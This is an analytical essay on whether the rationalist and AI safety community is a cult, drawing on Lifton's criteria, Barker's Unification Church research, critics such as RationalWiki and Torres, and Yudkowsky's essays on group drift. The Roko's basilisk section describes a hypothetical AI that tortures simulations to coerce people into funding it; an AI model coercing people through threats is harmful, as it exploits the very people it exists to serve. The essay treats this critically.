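# The charge that the rationalist and AI safety community is a cult

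## The community and what "cult" means

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and institutions that grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, and the internet forum LessWrong. It is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. Much of the work now called AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from advanced AI, started among them. Critics and some former members have called the community a cult for much of its history.

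### From a blog to the AI laboratories

The community's oldest institution is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000, when he was about twenty, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It predates the community, which gained its audience later through blogging. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, the essays on clear thinking that are the community's founding texts, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through his very long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

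In 2012 Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and two colleagues started the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an offshoot of MIRI that teaches the community's techniques at workshops. Many Bay Area rationalists share group houses, and some have polyamorous relationships with other rationalists, so one person's housemates, colleagues and partners can all come from the same circle. The community also overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

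People and ideas from this circle reached the AI industry early. Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started a conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel through it, and he became one of their first backers. Paul Christiano, who had done research with MIRI, led work on alignment at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Donors close to the community have put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies, laboratories and think tanks. By 2024, MIRI had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and it turned towards policy and public argument. The AI safety community is now much broader than the rationalist one.

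The number of rationalists is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a membership list. Reader surveys are the usual substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents for the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the community's best-known writer after Yudkowsky. These are blog readers who chose to fill in a form that would take 20 to 30 minutes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*. Some of them would not call themselves rationalists, and many rationalists will not have responded. LessWrong's own census is smaller (552 people gave their age in one earlier round) and no stricter about membership. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) explicitly invites readers who think they are "not really a rationalist". *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, which compares the blog's readers with the American public,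 treats respondents to either the ACX or the LessWrong survey as a reasonable approximation of the community. It puts the blog readers' mean age at 37.6, against 50.0 for the public.

So the looser community includes at least several thousand people. Far fewer must live and work mainly among other rationalists, but their number matters more to the charge, because a group can put more pressure on someone who lives with its members than on a subscriber.

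### Lifton's eight criteria

Psychiatrists and psychologists who write about cults tend to define them by how they treat people. Their commonest starting point is *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. From 1953 Lifton interviewed people who had gone through political re-education at the hands of the Chinese Communists, among them 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had fled the country, often over many months. Out of these interviews came eight features of an environment that can remake a person's beliefs:

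- Milieu control: the group controls what members read and hear and whom they talk to, and in the end what they allow themselves to think.
- Mystical manipulation: leaders arrange or reinterpret events so that they look like spontaneous proof of a higher purpose or of the leaders' special gifts.
- Demand for purity: the world divides into good and evil, and members who fall short of perfection feel guilt and shame.
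- Confession: members disclose their faults to a monitor or to the whole group, and leaders exploit what they learn.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is the final truth, and nobody may question it or the leader who speaks for it.
- Loading the language: members talk in a jargon that squeezes hard questions into short, final-sounding phrases. Lifton's name for such a phrase, "thought-terminating cliché", has passed into general use.
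- Doctrine over person: where a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the member has to deny or reinterpret the experience.
- Dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist. Lifton seldom meant this literally. Outsiders count as unsaved or unenlightened, and members shun anyone who leaves.

Lifton drew the list from a political programme, and a secular group can meet every item. Most groups with a purpose meet some of the items to a small degree. Hospital staff use jargon, for example, and Catholics confess. The criteria are therefore useful only if an observer asks how far a group meets each one and what happens to a member who refuses to go along.

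Lifton's later definition of a cult has three parts, and the eight criteria cover only one of them, thought reform. A cult also has a charismatic leader, who tends increasingly to replace the group's principles as the object of worship, and those at the top exploit ordinary members for money, sex or something else.

### The cultic milieu and the "new religious movement"

In 1972 the British sociologist Colin Campbell noted that most cults are short-lived and asked why new ones keep appearing. His answer was the "cultic milieu", a lasting underground of rejected or unorthodox ideas and the magazines, lectures and informal meetings that carry them. Seekers move from one teaching to another within it. Sometimes a few gather around a teacher and form a group, and when the group breaks up, its members drift back into the milieu. Campbell described the milieu as tolerant, with no boundary or leader,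 even when a group that grows out of it has both. Small groups such as Leverage Research and the Zizians formed in or near the rationalist community, so a critic who cites one of them needs to specify whether the charge is against that group or the community around it.

Many sociologists avoid the word "cult". In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, an account of her career, Eileen Barker (2011), a sociologist of religion at the London School of Economics, writes that in ordinary speech the label conveys very little about what a group believes or does but makes clear that the speaker disapproves of it. These sociologists instead use "new religious movement", which does not imply a judgment. Barker concedes that this term has problems too. The Hare Krishna movement does not consider itself new, because it traces its origins to a monk of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Transcendental Meditation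 argued in court that it was a technique and not a religion, because it hoped to teach in American public schools. Scientology has fought in courts around the world to be recognized as a religion, partly for the tax exemption.

"New religious movement" is also an awkward fit, because the community is largely secular. "High-demand group" is more useful here. It means a group that asks for an unusual share of its members' time, money, loyalty or obedience, whether or not it is religious.

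### Barker's study of the Unification Church

The popular picture of a cult comes in large part from the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose followers the press called Moonies. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, describes its Western converts in the 1970s as disproportionately young, white, middle-class and well educated. They gave up good prospects to sell flowers and hand out tracts on the street, and married strangers whom Moon had picked for them. Their parents could explain this only as brainwashing. Some, seeing no other remedy, paid "deprogrammers", occasionally tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they recanted.

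Barker set out to test the explanation. A young member had complained to her that a sociologist was about to speak on the Church, and that his only information came from the press and one disaffected ex-member. Barker answered that the Church let no scholars in, and the member asked whether she would study it if it did. Negotiating terms took about two years. She insisted on outside funding, and on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

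In the central part of the work, Barker followed more than a thousand people who had signed up in 1979 for one of the Church's live-in workshops in or near London, where the brainwashing was supposed to happen. Ninety per cent did not join. Most of those who did join left of their own accord within two years, and by 1981 fewer than 4 per cent of the original attenders were still members. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential converts at about the same time got very similar results. People could resist whatever the Church was doing at its workshops, and those who gave in could change their minds. This also helps explain why Britons believed there were tens of thousands of Moonies among them when there were fewer than 150. They noticed the converts and missed the leavers, which was part of the reason, and members also spent long hours in public places.

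Defenders of the mind-control model replied that a technique can work even if most people resist it, and that 4 per cent is a remarkable yield from one short workshop. At Billy Graham's evangelical rallies, only about 1 per cent of the audience came forward, and those people then went home to their jobs and families, whereas the Church's converts became full-time missionaries. The sociologist Stephen Kent argued that brainwashing, if it exists, is a technique for keeping members and is of little use for recruiting them. If so, the thing to study would be what a committed member would lose by leaving.

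These replies have some force, but they defend a weaker claim than the one the deprogrammers had made to parents. Barker's figures rule out a technique that works on nearly everyone and cannot be undone. They are also evidence against strong retention, since most people who joined had left within two years. But a count of workshop guests can show very little about the few who stayed for decades, what they gave up, and how free they felt to leave.

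The brainwashing story was also convenient. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Richardson lists some of those who benefit from it: public figures who would rather blame a technique than ask why gifted young people reject their values, and religious leaders facing a competitor. The story puts all the blame on the movement, which is usually too weak politically to object. That is a reason to check the story, but it doesn't prove it false, since the movement had an equally strong interest in saying that every convert had chosen freely.

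Barker saw how such interests affect the way people treat evidence at a meeting of FAIR, a British group for the relatives of converts. Four former members of different movements told the audience that the ideas and the enthusiasm had attracted them, and that after a while they had become disillusioned or had simply wanted to move on. The audience pressed them to say how they had been manipulated. When they would not, a woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this".

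### Four claims in one word

A person who calls a group a cult may be making any of four claims, and often makes all of them: that the group controls its members, that it defers to a leader, that its beliefs have the form of an apocalyptic religion, and that its beliefs are false. Some of these claims fit the Unification Church better than others. Its scripture taught that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930, and its members took Moon to be that Messiah, so it had both a leader and a prophetic timetable. But nine in ten of its workshop guests left without joining, which suggests that it had limited control over them.

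Whether a group controls its members depends on its conduct. The relevant evidence includes whether members can keep outside friends and their own money, what they lose by leaving, and how many leave. A claim that the group harms its members also requires a comparison with people outside it. Barker gives the example of suicide. The press will report that a man who killed himself belonged to a cult, but not that he was an Anglican, so two or three such stories are not evidence that the movement is harmful. Someone would have to compare its suicide rate with that of people of similar age and background, and the movement's rate could turn out to be lower.

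Deference can exist without control, since readers may take an author's word for everything while the author has no power over them. One can judge deference by whether members contradict the leader in public, whether they keep their standing afterwards, and whether their opinions change when the leader's do. Yudkowsky's own idea of a "cult attractor", a state towards which any group with a cause drifts unless it resists, concerns this sort of group behaviour and applies whatever the group believes.

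The third claim is about millenarianism, the belief in an imminent and total transformation of the world, often through catastrophe. The evidence for it is in the community's texts and practices, which critics can compare with those of known millenarian movements. Much of the argument over TESCREAL, an acronym two critics use to group rationalism with six related ideologies, is about such resemblances. Even a real resemblance doesn't show whether the belief is true, since people who warn of a flood will sound like prophets whether or not they are right.

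Only evidence and argument about AI can settle whether the beliefs are false. Barker's research centre, Inform, refuses on principle to judge whether a movement's non-empirical beliefs are true, because the methods of social science cannot test them. A forecast about AI can be tested, unlike a doctrine about the spirit world, but not by interviewing the people who believe it. How the group works is only indirectly relevant. If a thousand people hold a view because one person they admire holds it, their agreement is little more evidence for the view than that one person's opinion.

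## The critics' case: David Gerard, r/SneerClub and Émile Torres

Some of the community's longest-running critics write for RationalWiki, a volunteer-run site that mocks pseudoscience and the political right. One of them, David Gerard, is its system administrator and has edited it more than 30,000 times. He is also a Wikipedia administrator and runs Pivot to AI, a site hostile to the AI industry. RationalWiki's articles have no bylines and Gerard didn't write every sentence, but they make the case he is known for.

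### What RationalWiki objects to

RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, as it stood in 2021, has a section headed "Cult?". It mentions the accusation that the site is a personality cult of Yudkowsky, and concludes that LessWrong looks less like a cult than it once did, though the like-mindedness behind that impression hasn't faded. At one point search engines suggested "cult" to people who looked up LessWrong, and some users began writing "phyg", a simple encoding of "cult", instead.

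The editors mainly object to what newcomers learn and who they learn it from. The community treats the Sequences, which are longer than *The Lord of the Rings*, as required reading. Members therefore learn psychology from Yudkowsky rather than from Daniel Kahneman, whose research the essays popularize, and they absorb Yudkowsky's personal opinions along with it. The essays on quantum physics give a good intuitive explanation of the basics, but they also present the many-worlds interpretation, which many physicists reject, as though it were proven. They build up to an argument for preferring Yudkowsky's version of probabilistic reasoning to ordinary empirical science. A reader who knows no physics can't tell the accepted physics from Yudkowsky's own views. Members also rename existing philosophical ideas. For example, they call compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both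 be true, "requiredism."

The critics also object to LessWrong's association with neoreactionaries, bloggers who want authoritarian rule in place of democracy. LessWrong users discussed the merits of racism so politely that neoreactionaries took it as a welcome.

The same editors praise LessWrong's users for giving unusually large amounts to charity and for changing their minds when they hear a good argument, which is hard to reconcile with Lifton's "sacred science". Most of the criticism describes an insular school with an overrated teacher, so it concerns deference and hardly touches on control. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, goes further in one respect. Several people interviewed for it thought the Sequences supply the raw material for a cult, because they imply that readers who master the art of thinking will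 join a small elite shaping humanity's future. But Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult, and has kept his distance from community-building since the first group house.

### Roko's basilisk

Critics' favourite story about LessWrong began in July 2010. Users had been discussing "acausal trade", the idea that two agents who can each simulate the other might make a deal without communicating. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory similarly advises people to choose as though their choice determined what any accurate simulation of them will do. On 23 July a well-regarded user called Roko, then an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, applied these ideas to the superhuman, benevolent AI that the institute hoped to create.

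RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* reconstructs the reasoning in Roko's post. About 150,000 people die every day, so a benevolent AI would wish that people had built it sooner. It couldn't change the past, but it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew how important the project was and gave less than they could. It would do this by torturing simulations of them, and on a view of identity common on LessWrong, an accurate simulation of you is you. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would then have a reason to give more now. The AI would gain nothing by punishing someone who had never thought of the threat, because the threat could not have influenced them, so reading Roko's post made a reader worse off. Roko offered a way out that relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If you buy a lottery ticket and promise the winnings to AI research, some version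 of you will win and pay in full.

Some commenters complained that the post had put them in danger. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, since only such thinking could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and its comments, writing that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and banned the topic. Roko deleted his other posts and left. When he briefly returned, he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

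The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators searched the site for stray mentions and deleted threads full of counterarguments that could have helped frightened readers. Some of these readers wrote to RationalWiki for help, since it was almost the only site discussing the subject. In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users, 142 of 1,606 respondents (8.8 per cent) said the basilisk had made them anxious, and another 189 said it had, but only because they worried about everything. Nearly four in five said it never had. These figures are rough because the respondents were self-selected.

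LessWrong's page, also called *Roko's basilisk*, attributes the ban to a general policy against information hazards, ideas that may harm the people who learn them. It blames RationalWiki for spreading the assumption that users had accepted Roko's argument. The information-hazard explanation fits most of what Yudkowsky has said since. He has put at about zero the probability that a friendly AI would torture people who failed to help it, and has called removing the post "a huge mistake". The explanation fits his first comment less well, because he treated detailed thought about AI blackmail there as dangerous in itself and not merely upsetting.

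The affair is evidence that one man, Yudkowsky, could keep a subject off the community's main forum for five years, a small instance of what Lifton called milieu control. He couldn't control discussion elsewhere, though. Users protested, and the ban made the basilisk famous. The affair isn't good evidence that the community worshipped or feared a future machine god. It also doesn't look like exploitation, because Roko's argument was a reason to give everything one had to Yudkowsky's institute, and a leader who wanted to frighten donors would have left it up.

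### SneerClub, and a reply to Gerard

r/SneerClub is a Reddit forum for mocking rationalists and their allies. In 2023 a twin opened on Lemmy, a network of independently run forums that works much like Reddit, and by autumn 2025 it had about 1,200 readers. Its stated purpose is "hurling ordure at the TREACLES", an anagram of TESCREAL. The moderators want no debate unless it is amusing, and they ban "race scientists", who claim that races differ innately in intelligence. They also welcome posts about people making money out of AI doom. In a typical comment, stingpie (2025) complained that AI safety researchers "can be so dense sometimes".

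One argument for refusing to debate is that, if RationalWiki's editors are right, LessWrong's readiness to discuss anything politely let neoreactionaries establish themselves there. But when a forum collects the silliest things rationalists write and refuses to debate them, its readers can't tell how common those things are.

The best-known reply to Gerard is a long investigation of his Wikipedia editing that the blogger TracingWoodgrains published in 2024. It alleged that Gerard removes citations in bulk when their sources are deemed unreliable, with terse explanations and little regard for what each citation supports, and that he chooses which outlets' reliability to argue about. One of those outlets was the Huffington Post, and he also occasionally updated RationalWiki's harshly critical article about it. If the allegation is correct, Wikipedia and RationalWiki should not count as two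 independent sources of evidence against the community. Readers can still check the quotations from Yudkowsky in RationalWiki's articles without trusting Gerard.

### Torres and TESCREAL

Émile Torres makes the larger claim that the people racing to build AI and the people trying to stop them share a religion. Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian, grew up evangelical, left the faith and took up transhumanism, which filled what they have called "a religion-shaped hole". They wrote about humanity's far future alongside well-known transhumanists before turning against the movement. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (May 2026), they now consider themself an "ardent apostate".

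The argument begins with shared origins. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL for seven movements that they see as one bundle, in roughly historical order:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and lifespan;
- extropianism, a 1990s community that discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets;
- singularitarianism, the belief that AI will surpass human intelligence and that people should help bring this about;
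- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space;
- rationalism;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which makes the long-term future a key moral priority.

The historical links are real, since Yudkowsky was a regular on the extropians' mailing list and many of LessWrong's first users came from there. Torres extends these links to the AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to found it, and Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company". Torres and Gebru also argue that the prejudices of eugenics persist throughout the bundle, starting with Julian Huxley, the eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

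Torres argues that the movements promise immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven built among the stars. In Torres's account, the singularity resembles the Rapture, an AI apocalypse resembles the final judgment, and those who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Torres says that for a longtermist, the worst thing about extinction would be that trillions of future people would never be born, which would far outweigh eight billion deaths. Torres most fears what people might do to protect such a future. If the end is paradise, they ask, "what exactly is off the table"?

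People who believed all this might be expected to treat critics badly, and there is some evidence that critics are afraid. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of their movement, anonymously because they thought signing it would endanger their careers and funding. RationalWiki's editors say that a critic asked on LessWrong how to end harassment by its members, and that Yudkowsky told him he could begin every post on his blog with a statement that Yudkowsky is "a decent and honest person". The editors quote the reply at length but give no source for the harassment. Fear of losing a grant can arise in any small field with few funders, not only in a religion, but it does mean that people in the movement agree less than they appear to in public.

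The most detailed reply is *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argue from common premises, though they disagree about nearly everything to do with AI. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose similarities would be obvious to a medieval peasant. Torres's mistake, Brennan argues, is to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

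Brennan also denies that the argument depends on huge numbers of future people as much as Torres claims. People who think AI may kill everyone within 30 years have enough reason to act without counting the unborn, while those who don't will worry more about climate change, so the disagreement is about facts. As for extreme means, the conduct that Torres condemns is largely fundraising, advising governments and courting influential people, which every social movement does. The most serious example is Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries building dangerous AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that states have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research but never explains how it could be enforced without using force.

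The reply is strong against the last step of Torres's argument, but Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists sometimes act on repugnant conclusions that philosophers only debate, and "there, of course, comes the danger". Brennan calls stopping in time "getting off the crazy train" and admits that nobody has a principled account of where to do it. A treaty between governments is also very different from a private licence to do harm. To show that the beliefs supply such a licence, Torres would need cases in which members used them to justify harming people.

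The philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, objects to the concept of TESCREAL. He told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He also said that scholars have engaged with it little because Torres and Gebru use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres answered that the term is new and its use is growing, and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and "often racist". That may excuse the tone, but it doesn't explain why the concept leaves out the other strands.

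Some of the hostility between the camps is sectarian in tone. After an attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen called Yudkowsky's side an "apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of Charles Manson. Torres counts Andreessen as a member of the same religion. Brennan partly agrees, saying that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran".

### The Secular Solstice

Some critics make a shorter version of the religious charge without the acronym. deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, points out that people in every era have expected an imminent break in history, and that those who reply that this time is different, because they are smarter, are repeating what their predecessors thought. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* places today's predictions in a tradition that begins with Jewish messianic hopes in the first century. This record of failed predictions is a good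 reason to distrust anyone who predicts the end of the world, but it can't rule out extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.

The resemblance is also closer for some believers than for others. In the traditions that Just Tech describes, the end brings believers a perfect world as their reward. That fits Yudkowsky's views in 2000, when he wanted to hasten the singularity, better than his views today, since he now expects AI to kill everyone, believers included, unless governments stop it.

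The community does have a ritual, and it is the best place to test the comparison. Raymond Arnold, a web developer raised partly as a Catholic, held the first Secular Solstice for 19 friends in a New York apartment in 2011. He now helps to run LessWrong and has called himself a "village priest". On 6 December 2025 he led the Bay Area version in a 490-seat theatre in Berkeley, with a band and a 28-person choir. Royster, in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, describes chandeliers dimming as the songs and speeches grew darker. Arnold then sat on the edge of the stage and told the audience, his voice breaking, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights slowly came back, and the evening ended with hundreds of people singing about a distant day when humanity waves goodbye to the dying sun.

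The Secular Solstice is strong evidence for Torres's case. It has a liturgy, an apocalypse and a heaven among the stars, and one LessWrong user called it the most church-shaped thing they had seen outside a church. A commenter on *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, a Christian's criticism of the event, described rejection of faith as an unofficial test for full membership.

The organizer's treatment of dissent is harder to reconcile with the charge. In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold wrote that he had not meant to persuade anyone and had expected fewer than a quarter of attendees to share his pessimism. He had invited people to rehearsals who he thought would dislike the theme, and had rewritten speeches in response. Afterwards he offered refunds to anyone who left feeling worse, and warned future organizers against using a "somewhat-hypnotic" ritual to shape beliefs.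 One attendee publicly replied that the evening had been "depression as a service".

This is Arnold's own account, and it includes a failure. He wanted a speaker who had decided not to work on preventing extinction, but several candidates withdrew because the mood of the event didn't feel right to them. That is mild social pressure, though nobody had to impose it. The Solstice has much of the form of a religious service, but there is little sign that anyone must believe in order to belong.

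### The autumn of 2026

The charge reached a far larger public after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two months before his shares vested. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. In a post, he wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it may kill everyone before the decade ends, and that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. More than a hundred million people viewed Coxon's post within a day, and many of them wanted to know who the people making AI were.

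Ian Duncan, a software engineer, answered them at length in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He begins with Coxon and the Solstice and follows the connections outwards, through workshops that some former participants describe as coercive, a violent splinter group and an anti-democratic blogger with powerful friends. He calls the community a social scene and explicitly denies that it is a secret society. He is concerned that its friendships, funding and love affairs run through the organizations now asking for the public's trust. Huxiu's condensed Chinese version, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), gives his conclusion that those who assess AI and those they assess belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. The proposed remedies are compulsory disclosure, independent replication and outside oversight. The argument does not depend on whether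 the circle is a cult, and it would be sound if made about auditors or drug trials.

SE Gyges makes a much blunter case in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), arguing that Yudkowsky's circle is the true centre of AI safety and that everyone else in the field is in effect a smokescreen for it. The essay documents Yudkowsky's influence well, citing Altman's tribute and the introduction that led to DeepMind's first funding. But influence over how the field began is weak evidence of control over today's much broader field. Gyges also treats people's denials of influence as part of the pattern, which makes the claim hard to test. For "sex cult", Gyges cites an X post by roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who used the phrase as an insult and called Yudkowsky "a good man" in the same exchange. The post does not report sexual misconduct, and the reports of misconduct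 in the community deserve to be weighed one by one.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Faine Greenwood disputes the community's expertise. Greenwood imagines a government that neglects the risk of drones hitting airliners and instead pays young graduates and bloggers to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The comparison works only if the danger from AI is as fanciful as the dogs, which is the point in dispute.

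Both sides soon began arguing about motives. Ben Goertzel (2026) alleged in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the laboratories and had timed his exit with help from an effective altruist network. Goertzel is a leading proponent of cosmism, the C in Torres's acronym, and he accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere.

On the other side, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that people tied to the AI industry were driving the attacks on safety advocates. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. The most active accounts included political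 groups linked to the industry, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the White House, as well as commentators with no known industry ties.

Johnston picked accounts that were already pushing the attacks, so his data can show who amplified them but not what share of all the criticism came from industry. A spike after a huge news story would also be expected without any coordination. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are promoting fear of AI as well. Neither side's motives show whether its claims are true. Coxon may have had help with publicity, but Hubinger's reply suggests that he described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. Andreessen's firm has a financial interest in keeping AI unregulated, but that doesn't affect whether 40 or 50 friends are assessing one another's work.

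## Yudkowsky's answer: every cause drifts towards cultishness

In December 2007, long before the critics of 2026, Yudkowsky published a series of blog essays on how ordinary people turn a good cause into something like a cult. LessWrong did not exist yet, and the essays later became part of the Sequences. He thought that every group with a cause, his own included, is in danger of this, and that its members can resist only by working at it constantly.

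### Why a good cause gives no protection

Yudkowsky's *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007) begins with a press allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and were obsessed with banning critics. They had reportedly banned a productive user because one of them took the productivity as a sign of a spy. Yudkowsky had not checked the story, but he asked what would explain it if it were true. He thought it was enough that people favour their own side and think too well of whatever their side admires. He saw no need to assume a hidden flaw in the project or unusually authoritarian administrators.

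The "cult attractor" therefore pulls on any group with an unusual goal, whether good, bad or silly. Resisting it takes continuous effort, just as a house stays cooler than the street only while the air conditioner is running. Calling the cause "rationality" doesn't protect the group, any more than a sign that says "Cold!" would cool the house.

On this view, cultishness comes in degrees, so members should ask how much of it there is and where. Yudkowsky's example was science, where journals may favour famous authors and some editors try to prevent this by hiding authors' names from reviewers. A scientist can admit the problem without giving up on science.

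Readers raised some good objections in the comments on *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. One pointed out that the comparison with entropy strictly holds only if there are more possible cultish groups than sane ones. Another thought Yudkowsky had overcorrected, since a leader's character may matter a great deal in a particular case. The theory is also hard to test. Most charities and hobby clubs never become cults, but a defender of the theory can always say that they must have been resisting the drift.

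### Death spirals and evaporative cooling

The essays describe two mechanisms. The first, in *Affective Death Spirals* (Yudkowsky, 2007), starts from the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person or thing with one good quality has others. Someone attractive seems more honest, which may make them seem a little more attractive, but the effect usually dies out there. Yudkowsky compares this to a lump of uranium in which each splitting atom sets off, on average, less than one more. When admiration is stronger, each favourable judgment leads to more than one other, and the admiration keeps growing. A devoted Communist, for example, sees Marx's wisdom in every hamburger and every missed promotion. Each new use of the theory seems to confirm it, which feels good, so the believer looks for more. Yudkowsky's remedy is to require separate evidence for each further flattering claim.

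The other mechanism doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, argued that a group loses its doubters in the same way. Suppose ten members put the probability of some claim at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. Their average is 55 per cent. If the two most doubtful leave, the average rises to 65 per cent, although nobody's estimate has changed. The remaining eight now hear fewer objections, so some of them may become surer, and the person at 30 per cent now stands out as the most doubtful.

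Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissent and expelling people only well after it seems justified. He accepted that a forum has to exclude some people to get anything done.

Yudkowsky proposed evaporative cooling to explain why cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy. One of his sources was *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a group near Chicago that expected flying saucers to save it from a flood. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that the leader recanted and the group dissolved. Yudkowsky also cited the Jehovah's Witnesses, but Kelly reviews two earlier studies which found that failed predictions hurt the Witnesses' recruiting. Kelly adds that groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that don't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected Kelly of overstating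 the discrepancy, but had read neither the book nor the archives.

The arithmetic of evaporative cooling doesn't depend on the saucer group. But it describes only the people who stay, and after a bad enough shock hardly anyone may stay.

### The Ayn Rand circle

Yudkowsky's main cautionary example for rationalists was the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. She praised reason and individualism in her philosophy, Objectivism, yet ended up ostracizing people who contradicted her. In *Guardians of Ayn Rand*, he retells a story about a friend of Rand's who said he enjoyed the music of Richard Strauss. After the friend went home, Rand said this was why the two of them could never be real soulmates.

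Michael Shermer, a writer on pseudoscience, had argued in *The Unlikeliest Cult in History* (1993) that Objectivism itself had a "cultic flaw". As Yudkowsky understood him, the flaw was Rand's belief that certainty is possible. Yudkowsky replied that chemists are quite certain about atoms and haven't become a cult. He thought Rand's story was ordinary. Her admirers found nicer and nicer things to say about her, she enjoyed it too much to stop them, and she gave in to the temptation to crush people she disapproved of. When she expelled Nathaniel Branden, her lover and closest associate, over his affair with another woman, many Objectivists left too. Yudkowsky thought those who left were the voices of moderation, and he saw the aftermath as evaporative cooling. He thought the best advice Rand could have given her followers was "Study science, not just me!"

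Lifton's criterion of confession fits some of the harm done in Rand's circle better than runaway admiration does. An economist who attended an official Objectivist seminar in 1989 wrote for Econlib (2010) that a then-recent biography of Rand matched the experience. According to the biography, Branden was also the circle's therapist and sometimes revealed what members had told him in sessions. His former wife Barbara recalled that this made his denunciations far more damaging than Rand's. Branden, whose followers Yudkowsky counts as moderates, had therefore done some of the worst harm, and he did it by both hearing members' secrets and enforcing the group's standards.

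### Why he thinks "is this a cult?" is the wrong question

People interested in Yudkowsky's work often asked him nervously whether it was a cult. In *Cultish Countercultishness*, the last essay in the series, he explains that this annoyed him because a group can have some features of a cult without the rest, whereas an animal with cat DNA has all the other features of a cat. A group may admire its founder far too much and still let its members sleep, keep their money and go home. People who argue about whether a group is a cult tend to find one item on a checklist that fits, or one that doesn't, and stop there. Yudkowsky wanted them to look at each feature separately.

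He also suspected that the questioners were less afraid of being wrong or hurt than of looking weird. They would never ask the same question about a political rally, though partisans are very prone to the same errors. The fear of friends' disapproval may keep someone out of a strange group, but it will also keep them in once all their friends are members.

Yudkowsky argues that some practices are reason enough not to join a group, whether or not it is called a cult. His examples are sleep deprivation and threatening dissenters with beatings, and he sees no legitimate reason for either. He also lists isolation from family, daily confession of impure thoughts, and taking recruits' savings as marks of "real cults".

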